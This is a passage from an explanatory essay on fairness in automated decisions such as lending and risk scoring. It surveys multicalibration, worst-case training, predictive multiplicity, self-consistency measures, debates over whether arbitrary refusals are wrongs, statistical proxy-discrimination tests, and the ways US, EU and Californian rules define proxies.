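A larger C would cover more groups, and the number of past cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that multicalibration is as hard as weak agnostic learning, so the computing time can grow much faster. If C contained every possible group, the model would have to predict each person's outcome perfectly, which is impossible with a limited sample.

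For language models, software can sort texts into groups that nobody has named. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) describes work by Detommaso and colleagues, who multicalibrated scores for how likely a model's answer is to be made up. They formed the groups by clustering similar texts or by having a language model annotate them. Clustering loan applications might well produce a group of informal notes, but it might equally group the applications by what the money is for.

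Language models do have gaps of this kind. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that the confidence of English-centred models such as LLaMA3 matched their accuracy only in English. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies multicalibration to predictions of when a model's answers are reliable. The largest test so far is on conventional prediction models. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a multicalibration method used on a company's internal platform, where it improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy for 88.7 percent of more than 120 models. These papers provide evidence of better predictions, but little evidence about whether the models used acceptable reasons.

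Another difficulty is that a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so if the model refuses nearly all informal writers, the lender has few outcomes with which to correct it. The correction can also make a model use tone when it had previously ignored it. If informal writers default more often than the model predicts, the algorithm lowers their scores *because* they write informally. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not deal with unfairness already in the data.

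### Training for the worst-off group

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, changed how models are trained. Developers usually train a model to minimise its average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. A small group contributes little to the average, so the model can serve it badly. Members of that group may then stop using the system, which leaves even less data about them for the next round of training.

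The researchers' alternative is to minimise the loss on the worst plausible reweighting of the data:

maximum over Q of the average loss under Q, where the χ² distance from Q to the real data is at most (1/α − 1)²

Q is the data with some cases given more weight and others less, and the χ² distance measures how much the weights have changed. The developer has to supply only α, the share of the smallest group to be protected. The limit on the distance is 81 if α is 0.1 and 16 if α is 0.2. The researchers proved that the average loss of any group making up at least α of the population, whoever its members are, cannot exceed this maximum.

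In their simplest example, nine-tenths of the data points lie around −1 and one-tenth around 1, and the model has to choose a single number close to all of them. Minimising the average distance gives about −1, which leaves the minority 2 away. The worst-case method gives a number close to 0, so every point is about 1 away. It ignores every case whose loss is below a threshold and squares the amount by which each other loss exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.3, a loss of 0.2 is ignored, and a loss of 0.7 counts four times as much as a loss of 0.5.

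Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Crowdworkers used the systems to copy out tweets, then rated the systems. In simulations based on their responses, median satisfaction for the African-American English tweets rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would stay rose from 70 to 85 percent. Both figures fell slightly for the Standard American English tweets. The workers' comments suggest that they particularly valued help with slang.

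But the researchers themselves call their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions. The cases with the highest losses need not belong to any group that has suffered discrimination, and some may be errors in the data. If a clerk has recorded one in ten repaid loans as defaults, the method treats those borrowers like a badly served minority, and training will focus most on fitting the clerk's mistakes. Statisticians usually discard such outliers, and the researchers leave open whether any method can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data.

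### Equal errors and hidden reasons

The four definitions protect the informal applicant under quite different conditions.

| Definition | What replaces the list | Informal writers are protected if |
|---|---|---|
| Individual fairness | A measure of similarity | Whoever sets the measure regards the two notes as similar |
| Subgroup auditing | Combinations of listed traits | They largely coincide with one of the larger combinations |
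| Multiaccuracy and multicalibration | A class of searchable groups | The class includes them and the model underestimates their repayment |
| Worst-case training | A minimum group size | They are numerous enough and the model predicts their repayment badly |

If tone is unrelated to default, multicalibration looks like the best of these for the plumber, since it corrects the model without anyone having to argue about what is fair. If informal writers do default slightly more often, neither multicalibration nor worst-case training gives a reason to object to a lower score. Individual fairness still can, because the people who set d may decide that tone should not count even where it is predictive, which is the same judgement someone makes when adding tone to a list.

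Unequal error rates do not prove discrimination when outcomes are uncertain, so they are a poor guide to fairness. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives city A an 80 percent chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20 percent chance. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecasts match how often it rained in each city. But on the days that stayed dry, A had still been given an 80 percent chance of rain and B only 20 percent.

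A model can also have equal error rates across groups and still refuse people for an impermissible reason. For example, 1,000 people might apply for loans, all of whom would repay them, and 100 of whom write informally. The model wrongly refuses 10 of the informal writers because they used the most slang, and 90 of the other 900 applicants because of their debts. The error rate is 10 percent in both groups, so an auditor who compared error rates would not detect that the model had penalised slang.

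More data of the same kind might not help. Suppose every informal writer in the lender's files also has a short repayment history, and nobody else does. A model that penalises informal tone and a model that penalises short histories then make identical decisions on every file, so the tester can't distinguish them using any statistic computed from those decisions. The tester has to write a new application from someone with a long history and an informal style.

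## Measuring arbitrariness as disagreement between equally accurate models

A developer who trains a model twice on the same loan files, changing only the random numbers used in training, will often get two models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about some applicants. Predictive multiplicity is the existence of equally accurate models that decide the same person's case differently. Researchers call a collection of near-best models a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. If the models disagree about the plumber and the lender happens to deploy one that refuses the loan, the refusal is arbitrary in the sense of having no reason, because nothing about the plumber explains why the lender didn't deploy a model that would have approved it.

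Fairness researchers mostly measure arbitrariness by counting the people on whom equally accurate models disagree. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) uses two measures. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one rival model would reverse. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the developer switched to a single rival. In one test on COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants used to predict reoffending, ambiguity was 44 percent and discrepancy 17 percent, even though the rivals' error rates were at most one percentage point higher. In a version of the data about violent crime, the models gave conflicting predictions for 72.9 percent of African-Americans and 37.2 percent of white people.

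### Ten models and one applicant

Ambiguity counts a person in full even if only one rival out of a hundred disagrees. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, proposed a graded measure called self-consistency. It is the probability that two models from the same training process give a person the same answer. If B models produce B₀ refusals and B₁ approvals, the estimate is:

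self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Suppose the lender trains ten models, and seven refuse the plumber while three approve. Ten models make 45 pairs, of which 7 × 3, or 21, disagree. The other 24 agree, so self-consistency is 24/45, or 0.53. Two models picked at random agree only slightly more often than two coin tosses would, even with a seven-to-three majority. A nine-to-one split gives 0.8 and a unanimous decision gives 1. The same formula works for ten runs of one language model on the same application, although it then measures inconsistency within that model.

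Cooper and colleagues resampled the training data 101 times, trained a model on each sample and compared the models' predictions for the same people. Unlike studies of Rashomon sets, they did not select the models for equal accuracy. With random forests trained on COMPAS, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter the prediction was effectively a coin toss. The figures were almost identical across racial groups. On an older census dataset used to predict income, predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

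Letting the models vote does not help when they split evenly, so Cooper and colleagues added an option to abstain. Their system gives an answer only if self-consistency reaches a chosen level, such as 0.75, which requires about 85 of 101 models to agree. It would pass the plumber's file to a person or some other process. The system leaves many cases unanswered, including almost half of those in COMPAS, but it would have got many of them wrong. On the census data, the error rate was close to 40 percent for the people it did not classify and 8 percent for the rest.

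The researchers also found that most gaps in error rates between groups nearly disappeared once they took this variation into account. On COMPAS, the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white people was only 1.8 to 3 percentage points. They concluded that earlier studies, which usually compared a handful of models, had often reported chance variation as unfairness. Their finding concerns error rates, not the reasons behind the predictions.

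### Fairness methods can add disagreement

A lender that finds unequal error rates can correct its model with one of many published methods. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) tested whether such corrections also make decisions less arbitrary. They trained ten models on the same data with different random seeds, applied a fairness correction to each, and compared each person's scores across the models. When predicting students' performance at school, the original models mostly agreed. After the correction, they agreed on roughly half the students, but for 20 percent the prediction was close to a coin flip.

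On data from Brazil's college entrance exam, corrections cut the gap in error rates between racial groups from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67 to 66 percent. Those figures don't show that two of the methods also made scores much less stable for half of the students. Another method produced models that agreed on 90 percent of the students.

Long and colleagues show how a fairness requirement can increase disagreement between equally accurate models. In their example, a model approves everyone above a cut-off on a single scale. The most accurate cut-off is 0, but it produces an error gap of 0.15 between two groups. If the developer allows a gap of at most 0.1, 0 is no longer acceptable, and two other cut-offs are equally good. The decision for anyone who falls between them then depends on which one the developer picks.

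They also prove that equal accuracy across groups does not limit how much models can disagree. For example, ten models could each misjudge a different tenth of every group. All ten would be 90 percent accurate for every group, yet every person would get one answer that contradicts the other nine.

Their remedy is an ensemble that averages the scores of several corrected models. The chance that two such averages differ noticeably for a given person falls exponentially as the developer adds models. The mathematical guarantee is loose, requiring about 220 models to ensure, with 95 percent probability, that two averages differ by less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the experiments, averaging 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on the school data returned disagreement to its level before the correction. The averages also stayed fair, though Long and colleagues could not prove that they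 always would. The method is hard to use with large models because it requires training so many copies.

### Reoffending scores in Catalonia

Prison staff in Catalonia have used a scoring system called RisCanvi since 2009 to help judge whether inmates will reoffend. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built possible replacements from the records of about 17,500 releases and collected 78 of similar accuracy. They found much less disagreement than earlier studies had. For people released in 2019, two of these models picked at random agreed 91 percent of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent of the people. Singh and Castillo also derive a formula showing that, in theory, 78 models that are each wrong about 35 percent of people can agree as little as 54 percent of the time on average.

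The disagreements mostly concerned people whose scores were close to the cut-off. Singh and Castillo suggest that agreement may have been high partly because they restricted the models, for example by ensuring that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a score. Even so, the models gave quite different weights to the inmates' characteristics, so two models could classify a person the same way for different reasons.

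The researchers propose using the lowest risk score from any model in disputed cases, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with ordinary models trained on the same data, this policy reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly classified as reoffenders from 43.0 to 27.8 percent. It also raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0 to 31.1 percent, although the current system misses 84.3 percent. The lender could likewise approve anyone whom at least one model approves. The plumber would then get a loan, because three of the ten models approve it, and the lender would bear the cost of any extra defaults.

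### A field experiment in college admissions

The effect of model disagreement on an applicant also depends on how people use the scores. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this at a selective American university. They trained one model on one year of past admissions decisions and another on two years. The models were about equally accurate but placed 73.2 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 cycle, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. This let them study the effect of a more or less favourable score without giving anyone a score from a model known to be worse.

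The difference between the scores had no measurable effect on final decisions. Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, showing the higher one raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The effect also did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened.

Lee and colleagues say their data rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point. But only about 4 percent of these applicants got in, so an extra percentage point would improve the average applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment shows that the scores did not dictate the outcome, but they may have had a modest influence.

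The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention. They may have given the score little weight, or relied on it but ignored small differences. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. When a lender lets its model decide alone, no officer is there to discount the score or overlook small differences in it.

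### Whether an arbitrary refusal is a wrong

Cooper and colleagues consider arbitrary predictions intuitively unfair. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that a single private lender or employer does not usually wrong anyone by deciding arbitrarily. They mainly mean deciding for a wrong reason, one that does not serve the decision-maker's own aims. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces will miss good candidates. But Creel and Hellman argue that a rejected candidate who objects to this is in effect claiming that the employer has a duty to pursue its own interests efficiently, and they see no basis for such a duty.

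Creel and Hellman respond similarly to related complaints. Applicants would like a predictable process, but they have a right to one only in special circumstances, such as when an employer has advertised its criteria and people have relied on them. Treating like cases alike requires a purpose for judging which cases are alike. A lender's purpose is to find profitable borrowers, so this complaint leads back to the first. Refusing people because of their race is wrong, but not because it is arbitrary, since race may help to predict what the lender wants to know. Creel and Hellman make an exception for criminal justice, where so much is at stake that officials have a duty to be accurate.

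Their conclusion changes when many institutions apply the same rule. A thousand hiring managers have different quirks, so a candidate rejected by one can try another. But suppose the few Williams College graduates in a set of training data all happened to default on their loans. A model could learn to reject every Williams graduate, and if most lenders used it, those graduates could hardly borrow anywhere. Exclusion on this scale is a serious harm that needs justification, and an arbitrary rule doesn't have even the weak justification of making money. Having several software companies may not prevent the problem, because models trained on the same data can learn the same accidental patterns.

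One reply is that individual lenders should be held to a higher standard. If baseless criteria are disrespectful, as *When is automated decision making legitimate?* holds, the applicant's complaint is that the lender refused something important without a reason, regardless of the effect on the lender's profits. Creel and Hellman accept that lenders should consider applicants' interests, but deny that this obliges them to choose criteria that serve the lender well. Their position is least convincing when a careless refusal would seriously harm the applicant and a better test would cost the lender little.

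Creel and other researchers have since extended the concern about scale to rules that are not arbitrary. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) draws on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision point that controls access to later opportunities. The paper discusses an imaginary society that gives all its rewards to warriors and selects them with a single test. Even if every child received the same training, those with other talents would have no route to success. A severe bottleneck can therefore deny equal opportunity even if its criterion is good. If tone did predict default, there would still be an objection to every lender using it.

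### Lotteries and a diversity of models

Creel and Hellman favour breaking up monopolies in screening software and adding some randomness to the algorithms. If ten lenders use one model that always refuses the plumber, applying to all ten is pointless. If each lender held its own lottery, in which borderline applicants had a 30 percent chance, the plumber's chance of at least one approval would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. The draws have to be independent. If the software company made one draw for all ten lenders, the chance would stay at 30 percent. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, also describes deliberate randomness as a possible answer to uniform outcomes, and distinguishes it from the uncontrolled arbitrariness that developers introduce by accident.

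People often view lotteries unfavourably, as Singh and Castillo note. A lottery can also weaken a bad reason's influence without removing it. For example, formal writers might have a 60 percent chance of being selected, while informal writers with the same figures have a lower one.

Lotteries also conflict with the ensemble remedy, which makes a lender's answers more stable. If every lender averages models trained on the same data, they will all tend to refuse the same people. Some applicants could then be unable to borrow from anyone, even with almost perfect self-consistency across the market.

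Jain and colleagues prefer diverse models and routes to opportunity, with some decision-makers relying on different features and values. This would help the plumber if at least one lender ignored tone. But few companies can build their own screening systems, and collecting separate training data is expensive.

### Whether Canadian discrimination law applies

*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues, 2024) examines whether Canadian law covers these harms. Under the test from *Moore v. British Columbia* (2012), complainants must show that they have a protected characteristic, that they experienced an adverse impact, and that the characteristic was a factor in it. An employer can then try to justify what it did.

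Ganesh and colleagues imagine an Ontario employer choosing between two hiring models that are equally accurate and equally fair to groups. The models recommend the same majority candidates but different candidates from an ethnic minority, so the choice of model matters more to minority candidates. The researchers argue that this is an adverse impact because minority candidates are less able to predict the result, decide where to apply or work out how to improve their chances. In their view, a rejected minority candidate would therefore have a prima facie case of discrimination, which the employer would have to answer.

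The argument is untested, and Ganesh and colleagues cite no real case about multiplicity. They assume that the employer told the candidate about the alternative models, which few employers would do. Applicants also rarely know how a hiring model works, so majority candidates may not be able to plan much better even if their results are more stable. The evidence is also limited. In an experiment with 2,779 records of job applicants, they found that models disagreed more about women than about men, but their legal example concerns ethnicity.

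Ganesh and colleagues accept that discrimination law does not cover the case that most concerns Creel and Hellman, in which one model dominates a sector and always rejects the same people, but the rejections have no connection with a protected characteristic. To claim discrimination, the plumber would have to connect informal writing with such a characteristic. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that competition law might help by limiting one vendor's dominance, but they recognise that rival vendors could still train on the same data.

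### Why agreement does not rule out bad reasons

Suppose all ten of the lender's models refuse the plumber because of tone. Self-consistency is then 1, the best possible score, and a system that abstains only when models disagree will issue the refusal. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that models can be perfectly self-consistent and wrong. Long and colleagues illustrate the same problem with two models that make identical errors, most of them in one group, so ambiguity is zero even though both models are unfair. The lender's models are likely to agree in this way if loan officers marked down informal notes for years, because almost any sample of the old files will contain that pattern.

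Averaging can make a shared bias harder to notice, because it removes the variation between models but keeps the bias. In the original example, seven models refused the plumber and three approved. Suppose each model would have scored the application 20 points above the cut-off if the note had been formal, but deducts between 10 and 50 points for informal writing, 30 on average. The models that deduct more than 20 points refuse. The ensemble deducts 30, which puts the plumber 10 points below the cut-off, so it refuses every time.

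Disagreement can sometimes help a tester find an impermissible reason. If only some of the models had learned to penalise an informal tone, informal applicants might have lower self-consistency than formal applicants with the same figures. But the tester would have to think of comparing the two styles, and low self-consistency may only mean that an applicant is close to the cut-off, as it often did in Catalonia. In the ten-model example, rewriting the plumber's note formally would reveal the penalty immediately, because all ten models would then approve the loan.

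## Statistical tests for proxies in the data

The lender never gave its models anyone's religion, but the models can still treat members of one religious community worse if other details in the files reveal who belongs to it. Statistical tests can find such details if the tester knows or can estimate which applicants are members. The simplest tests need only the applicants' data, while the more informative ones also need access to the models.

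### Why deleting the trait fails

Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, give two reasons why leaving a trait out of the data is not enough. If loan repayment differs between groups, any sufficiently accurate prediction of repayment will differ too. Other features also often indicate the omitted trait, as postcodes indicate ethnicity in a segregated city. Free text contains even more of this information. For example, a language model can infer race from the name of a college.

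*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) shows how easily a model can rely on a proxy for a deleted trait. The paper uses the Adult dataset, about 48,000 US census records that researchers often use to test fairness methods. In its scenario, a bank removes gender from the data, trains a decision tree to predict income, and lends to people whose predicted income exceeds $50,000. The tree's first branch depends on each person's relationship to the head of the household, which can reveal gender because two of the possible values are "husband" and "wife".

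American lenders have looked for proxies for decades, mostly by reading through the features in their data. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about the process. Many firms begin by asking whether each feature is protected and whether it is intuitively connected with creditworthiness. One current or former regulator described colour-coded lists in which red features are banned, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible link to credit. Firms then check whether a feature is highly correlated with a protected trait, but regulators have not given them a numerical threshold.

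### Predicting the trait from the features

Proxy capacity is the extent to which someone can recover a protected trait from a feature. The obvious measure is a statistic such as correlation or mutual information, which shows how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. On the scale Weerts and colleagues used, 0 means the variables are independent and 1 means they are interchangeable.

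In the Adult data, the "relationship" feature scored only 0.271 as a proxy for sex, though this was the highest score of any feature tested. Yet a simple table of counts shows that two of its categories identify sex almost perfectly, since 19,715 of the 19,716 husbands were men and 2,328 of the 2,331 wives were women. The overall score was low because the other categories, such as "own child", contained many people of both sexes.

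Relationship is a simple proxy, meaning a single feature linked to the trait. A complex proxy is a set of features that reveal the trait only together. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that later admitted girls. Attendance and age are each weak evidence of a person's sex, but anyone who attended the school and is old enough to have left before it admitted girls must be male. A tester who checks features one at a time will miss a complex proxy.

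The tester can look for complex proxies by training a second model to predict the trait from all the features at once. This model should be the same type as the one making the decisions, so that it can detect the same kinds of pattern. If the second model predicts religion no better than a guess based on the size of each group, the lender's model probably cannot pick out the religious community either. If it predicts religion well, the tester still doesn't know which features are responsible or whether the lender's model uses them.

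The second model also needs examples of people whose trait is known, which lenders seldom have. Many estimate race from surnames and addresses, a method that the CFPB described in a white paper. One engineer whom Black and colleagues interviewed said that firms mostly tested for unequal results by race and sex because they believed this satisfied regulators, although the law protects other traits too. Such testing would probably not cover the religious community in the loan example.

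Many lenders also keep demographic data from the people who build their models, because they fear that using it would itself count as discrimination. One engineer said that modellers could be told to change a model without being allowed to see the analysis it failed. Another firm lets its modellers run an automatic bias estimate but limits how often, because someone who ran it 150 times could infer the demographic data.

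### Proxies for part of a group

A feature can matter legally even if it identifies only some members of a group. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a British council gave free entry to its swimming pool to anyone who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so men aged 60 to 64 had to pay while women their age did not. The rule made no difference to most men, but everyone it disadvantaged was a man. That was enough to make it direct discrimination, the British and EU counterpart of disparate treatment.

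The classification matters because a company can usually defend indirect discrimination by showing a good reason for its rule, but generally cannot defend direct discrimination this way. EU law treats a criterion as directly discriminatory if it is "inextricably linked" to a protected trait, as pregnancy is to sex. Weerts and colleagues argue that where same-sex couples cannot marry, marriage as a criterion in a credit model is inextricably linked to sexual orientation. The link holds for gay applicants but not for straight ones, who may be married, divorced or single, so a statistic averaged over all applicants would understate it.

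The courts have not said exactly how close the link between a feature and a trait must be. British judges require an exact correspondence, so that only people with the trait lose out. The EU's Court of Justice was less strict in *WABE* (2021), when it held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous religious or political signs could be direct discrimination because some religions require a head covering. Weerts and colleagues conclude that a strong correlation is probably not enough, and that a claimant should also be able to argue that the feature would not have applied to them but for the trait.

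Informal writing would almost certainly fail that test, since people of every religion write informally. Under EU law, a lender's use of it could at most support a claim of indirect discrimination, and the lender could try to justify the practice with repayment data.

### A threshold that depends on the size of the group

A statistical test for such partial links appeared in November 2026. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, divides the values of a feature into regions, such as tenths of the income scale or individual countries of birth. The test then finds the region where members of the protected group are most concentrated. It flags the feature if their share of that region reaches:

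T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants. B is the strength of evidence the tester requires, defined as how many times more common the region must be among group members than among everyone else. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research, has patents pending on some of the methods and would benefit if regulators accepted them.

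Suppose the lender's religious community makes up 3 percent of applicants, and 40 percent of those who write "u" for "you" belong to it. The lender sets B at 19, the value Sharma uses for illustration. Then Bπ is 0.57, and T is 0.57/(0.97 + 0.57), or about 0.37. Since 0.40 exceeds 0.37, the spelling counts as a proxy. Members of the community are about 21.6 times as likely as other applicants to write this way, although most people who do so are not members.

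A lender that used a fixed cut-off of 0.95 would not flag the spelling. The table compares the two approaches.

| Group's share of applicants | T when B is 19 | Value of B needed to reach a fixed cut-off of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.37 | 614 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 76 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 19 |
| 80% | 0.99 | 4.75 |

The fixed cut-off flags a feature of a 3 percent minority only if it is 614 times as common among them as among everyone else, but for an 80 percent majority, 4.75 times is enough. The formula requires equally strong evidence for both groups.

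Sharma first tried the test on artificial data in which the right answer was known. One feature had a pocket of group members in the middle of its range and few elsewhere. With the strongest link tested, group members made up an estimated 91 percent of the pocket, yet the correlation between the feature and the group was only 0.02, because correlation measures a steady rise or fall.

On the Adult data, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for male and "wife" as a proxy for female. It also flagged work as a private household servant as a proxy for female, because 94 percent of the people in that job were women. Among countries of birth, it flagged Jamaica and Haiti as proxies for Black, and China, India, Vietnam and several others as proxies for Asian or Pacific Islander. Mutual information gave a misleading ranking, because birth in the United States scored higher for the Asian and Pacific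 Islander group than birth in any of the flagged countries, although only 1 percent of people born in the United States belonged to that group.

Flagging a variable as a proxy does not settle whether the law treats it as one. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court of Justice refused to presume that a person's country of birth establishes their ethnic origin. So a Danish or German court might reject a link that easily passes Sharma's test.

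Using smaller regions in the test reveals smaller pockets but produces more false alarms, and the highest share found among many regions overstates the true share. Sharma therefore recommends a cautious lower estimate of each share. Estimated race labels instead make shares look too low. If an estimator gives group members a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1, a region where 95 percent of people are members appears to contain only 86 percent. The lender can lower T to compensate, but this correction fails for postcodes when the estimator relies on addresses.

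### Adjusting a proxy instead of deleting it

Lenders normally remove a feature once they identify it as a proxy, and lose whatever it contributed to the prediction. Sharma instead proposes adding a correction to each person's value for that feature. A second model calculates the correction from the person's other features, and is trained to make the group less concentrated while changing the values as little as possible. This model needs the protected trait only during training.

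Sharma tested this on Californian census data by predicting whether people earned more than $50,000. With B set at 3, having no high school diploma was a proxy for the census category "some other race". Removing education reduced the model's accuracy from 0.896 to 0.887, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. One version of the correction cut the group's highest share of any region from 29 to 16 percent, and the adjusted feature kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that removal would have lost. Adding random noise to the feature was much less efficient.

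This method reduces only simple proxy capacity. The decision model receives both the adjusted feature and the features used to calculate the correction, so a flexible enough model could learn to undo the correction and recover the original values. Sharma says that several features together may still reveal the group, and recommends also checking for unequal results. American law is also unsettled on whether a lender may use protected traits this way during development.

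### What the model does with a proxy

A feature that reveals a trait does no harm if the model doesn't use it. Most photographs of faces reveal skin colour, but not every program that analyses them treats people differently because of it. Datta and colleagues therefore defined proxy use to require that some step in the model's calculation be strongly associated with the protected trait and also influence the final decision.

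They explained the need for both conditions with the example of a bank that knows its applicants' postcodes. If the bank lends only in white areas, it is using postcode as a proxy for race. If it lends in one white area and one Black area for unrelated reasons, it is using postcode but not as a proxy. In a third version, the bank favours white areas but disguises this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest and will probably turn them down. Race and loan offers are then no longer associated, so comparing offer rates would not reveal the bias. The program still contains the step that separates white areas from Black ones, so it still meets the definition of proxy use.

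To find proxy use, Datta and colleagues measure each step of the program for its association with the protected attribute and its influence on the decision. They use a form of mutual information to measure association. To measure influence, they replace the step's result with the result for another randomly chosen person and record how often the decision changes. If both figures exceed the chosen thresholds, a person judges whether the use is acceptable. If it isn't, the software replaces part of the calculation with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least.

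The researchers leave that judgement to people because a statistical link cannot settle it. In a model trained on 125 Japanese credit applications that omitted gender, unemployment was associated with gender and affected the decisions. The researchers thought a lender might be able to defend its use as a business necessity. They also noted that American law did not treat voluntary characteristics such as hairstyle as proxies, even when highly correlated with race. A lender could try the same argument for an informal style of writing.

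Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapted the definition to scores that add up weighted features. If feature Xᵢ has weight βᵢ, a component of the score is any sum of the form:

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

A component can include all, part or none of each feature's contribution. The component's association is the square of its correlation with the trait, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the whole score. The model has proxy use if any component reaches both a minimum association ε and a minimum influence δ.

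Suppose the lender's scores have a variance of 100 and the contribution from tone has a variance of 20, so the influence of tone is 0.2. If its correlation with membership of the religious community is 0.3, its association is 0.09. Both values exceed 0.05, and Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above that, so tone would count as a proxy.

The software cannot check every component because there are infinitely many. Instead, it searches for the most influential component among those with an association of at least ε. The exact search sometimes stops early. A faster approximation overestimates influence, so it can raise false alarms, but if it finds no proxy, there is none at those thresholds.

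The method also allows for business necessity by letting a lender exempt one feature, such as repayment history, whose use it considers justified. A component is exempt if it stops being a proxy once repayment history is taken out, and if it is not much more closely associated with the trait than repayment history alone. Without the second condition, a lender could combine the exempt feature with others to make a stronger proxy and still claim the exemption.

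Yeom and colleagues tried this on two sets of law-enforcement data. The first came from Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which police used to estimate who was likely to be involved in a shooting. The researchers did not have the model behind the list, so they built an approximation that explained about 80 percent of the variation in its scores. Across 290,085 people, they found only weak proxies for race. No component with an association of 0.04 or more had an influence above 0.05.

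With gang membership exempted, all the remaining components had associations below 0.033, which suggests that gang membership accounted for much of the proxy use. But the exemption may not have been justified, because gang membership was the feature most closely associated with race. If officers recorded Black men as gang members on weaker evidence than they did white men, the exemption would hide the part of the model that most needed checking.

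The second dataset described 1,994 American communities. The researchers trained a model to predict violent crime from 90 features, none of which directly measured race, and looked for proxies for the difference between the Black and white shares of the population. The highest association for a single feature was 0.73. A combination of 58 features reached 0.85, with an influence of 0.34. Exempting any one feature made little difference, because others could take its place. A lender that reviews features one by one could approve all 58 without noticing that they form a proxy in combination.

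These methods need access to the model's calculation, and they work best when it has recognisable steps. Datta and colleagues tested decision trees, but a language model has no comparable list of conditions. A tester who cannot access the calculation has to rely on counterfactual pairs. Weerts and colleagues point out that these are fairly easy to build for a word such as "women's" on a CV, but hard for subtle signs of gender in writing style, because the tester must know which changes would make the writing seem more male or female.

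### How regulators define a proxy

Regulators have not agreed on what a proxy is. Under a definition that Sharma attributes to the Federal Reserve, a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome *solely* through its link with a protected trait. If tone predicts default among people of the same religion, it is not a proxy for religion under this definition, however closely the two are related. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) quotes a rival view, that a lender should not use a feature if it remains significantly correlated with race after accounting for credit risk. A particular tone could pass the first test and fail the second, for instance if it predicted default in every group but was more common in one group among people with equal credit risk.

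California adopted a broader definition for employment. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines a proxy as a "characteristic or category closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act", but sets no numerical threshold for the correlation. An employer that uses a proxy that discriminates breaks the rule, even if it did not choose the proxy for that purpose, unless a defence applies. Courts can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and how it responded to the results. The rules were due to take effect on 1 October 2025, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025).

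Federal agencies have moved towards defining proxies by intention. Under the CFPB's 2026 commentary, which the NCLC quotes, neutral criteria count as proxies only if they are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" by protected trait. The Department of Justice's July 2025 guidance for organisations that receive federal funding, summarised by the law firm Pillsbury, takes a similar position. The guidance's targets include measures meant to help minorities. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025), the non-binding part of the guidance discourages the use of "lived experience" and "socioeconomic status" in hiring.

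If the lender's model penalised tone by accident, the statistical tests could show that tone correlates closely with religion, but not that the lender intended to exclude anyone. The same correlation would matter more to a California employer that screened the plumber for a job. A lender that knew about the correlation and kept using tone would be in a worse position, although knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it.

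### Thresholds, combinations and missing traits

None of the tests determines where the lender should set the threshold. In Sharma's census example, having no high school diploma counted as a proxy when B was 3. With B at 19, T for the same group would be about 0.72, and education would pass easily. The data are identical in both cases, so the lender has to decide how much a feature may reveal before it becomes unacceptable. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) reports that there is no clear legal test for proxies and suggests that lawmakers could develop caps as courts and developers learn more.

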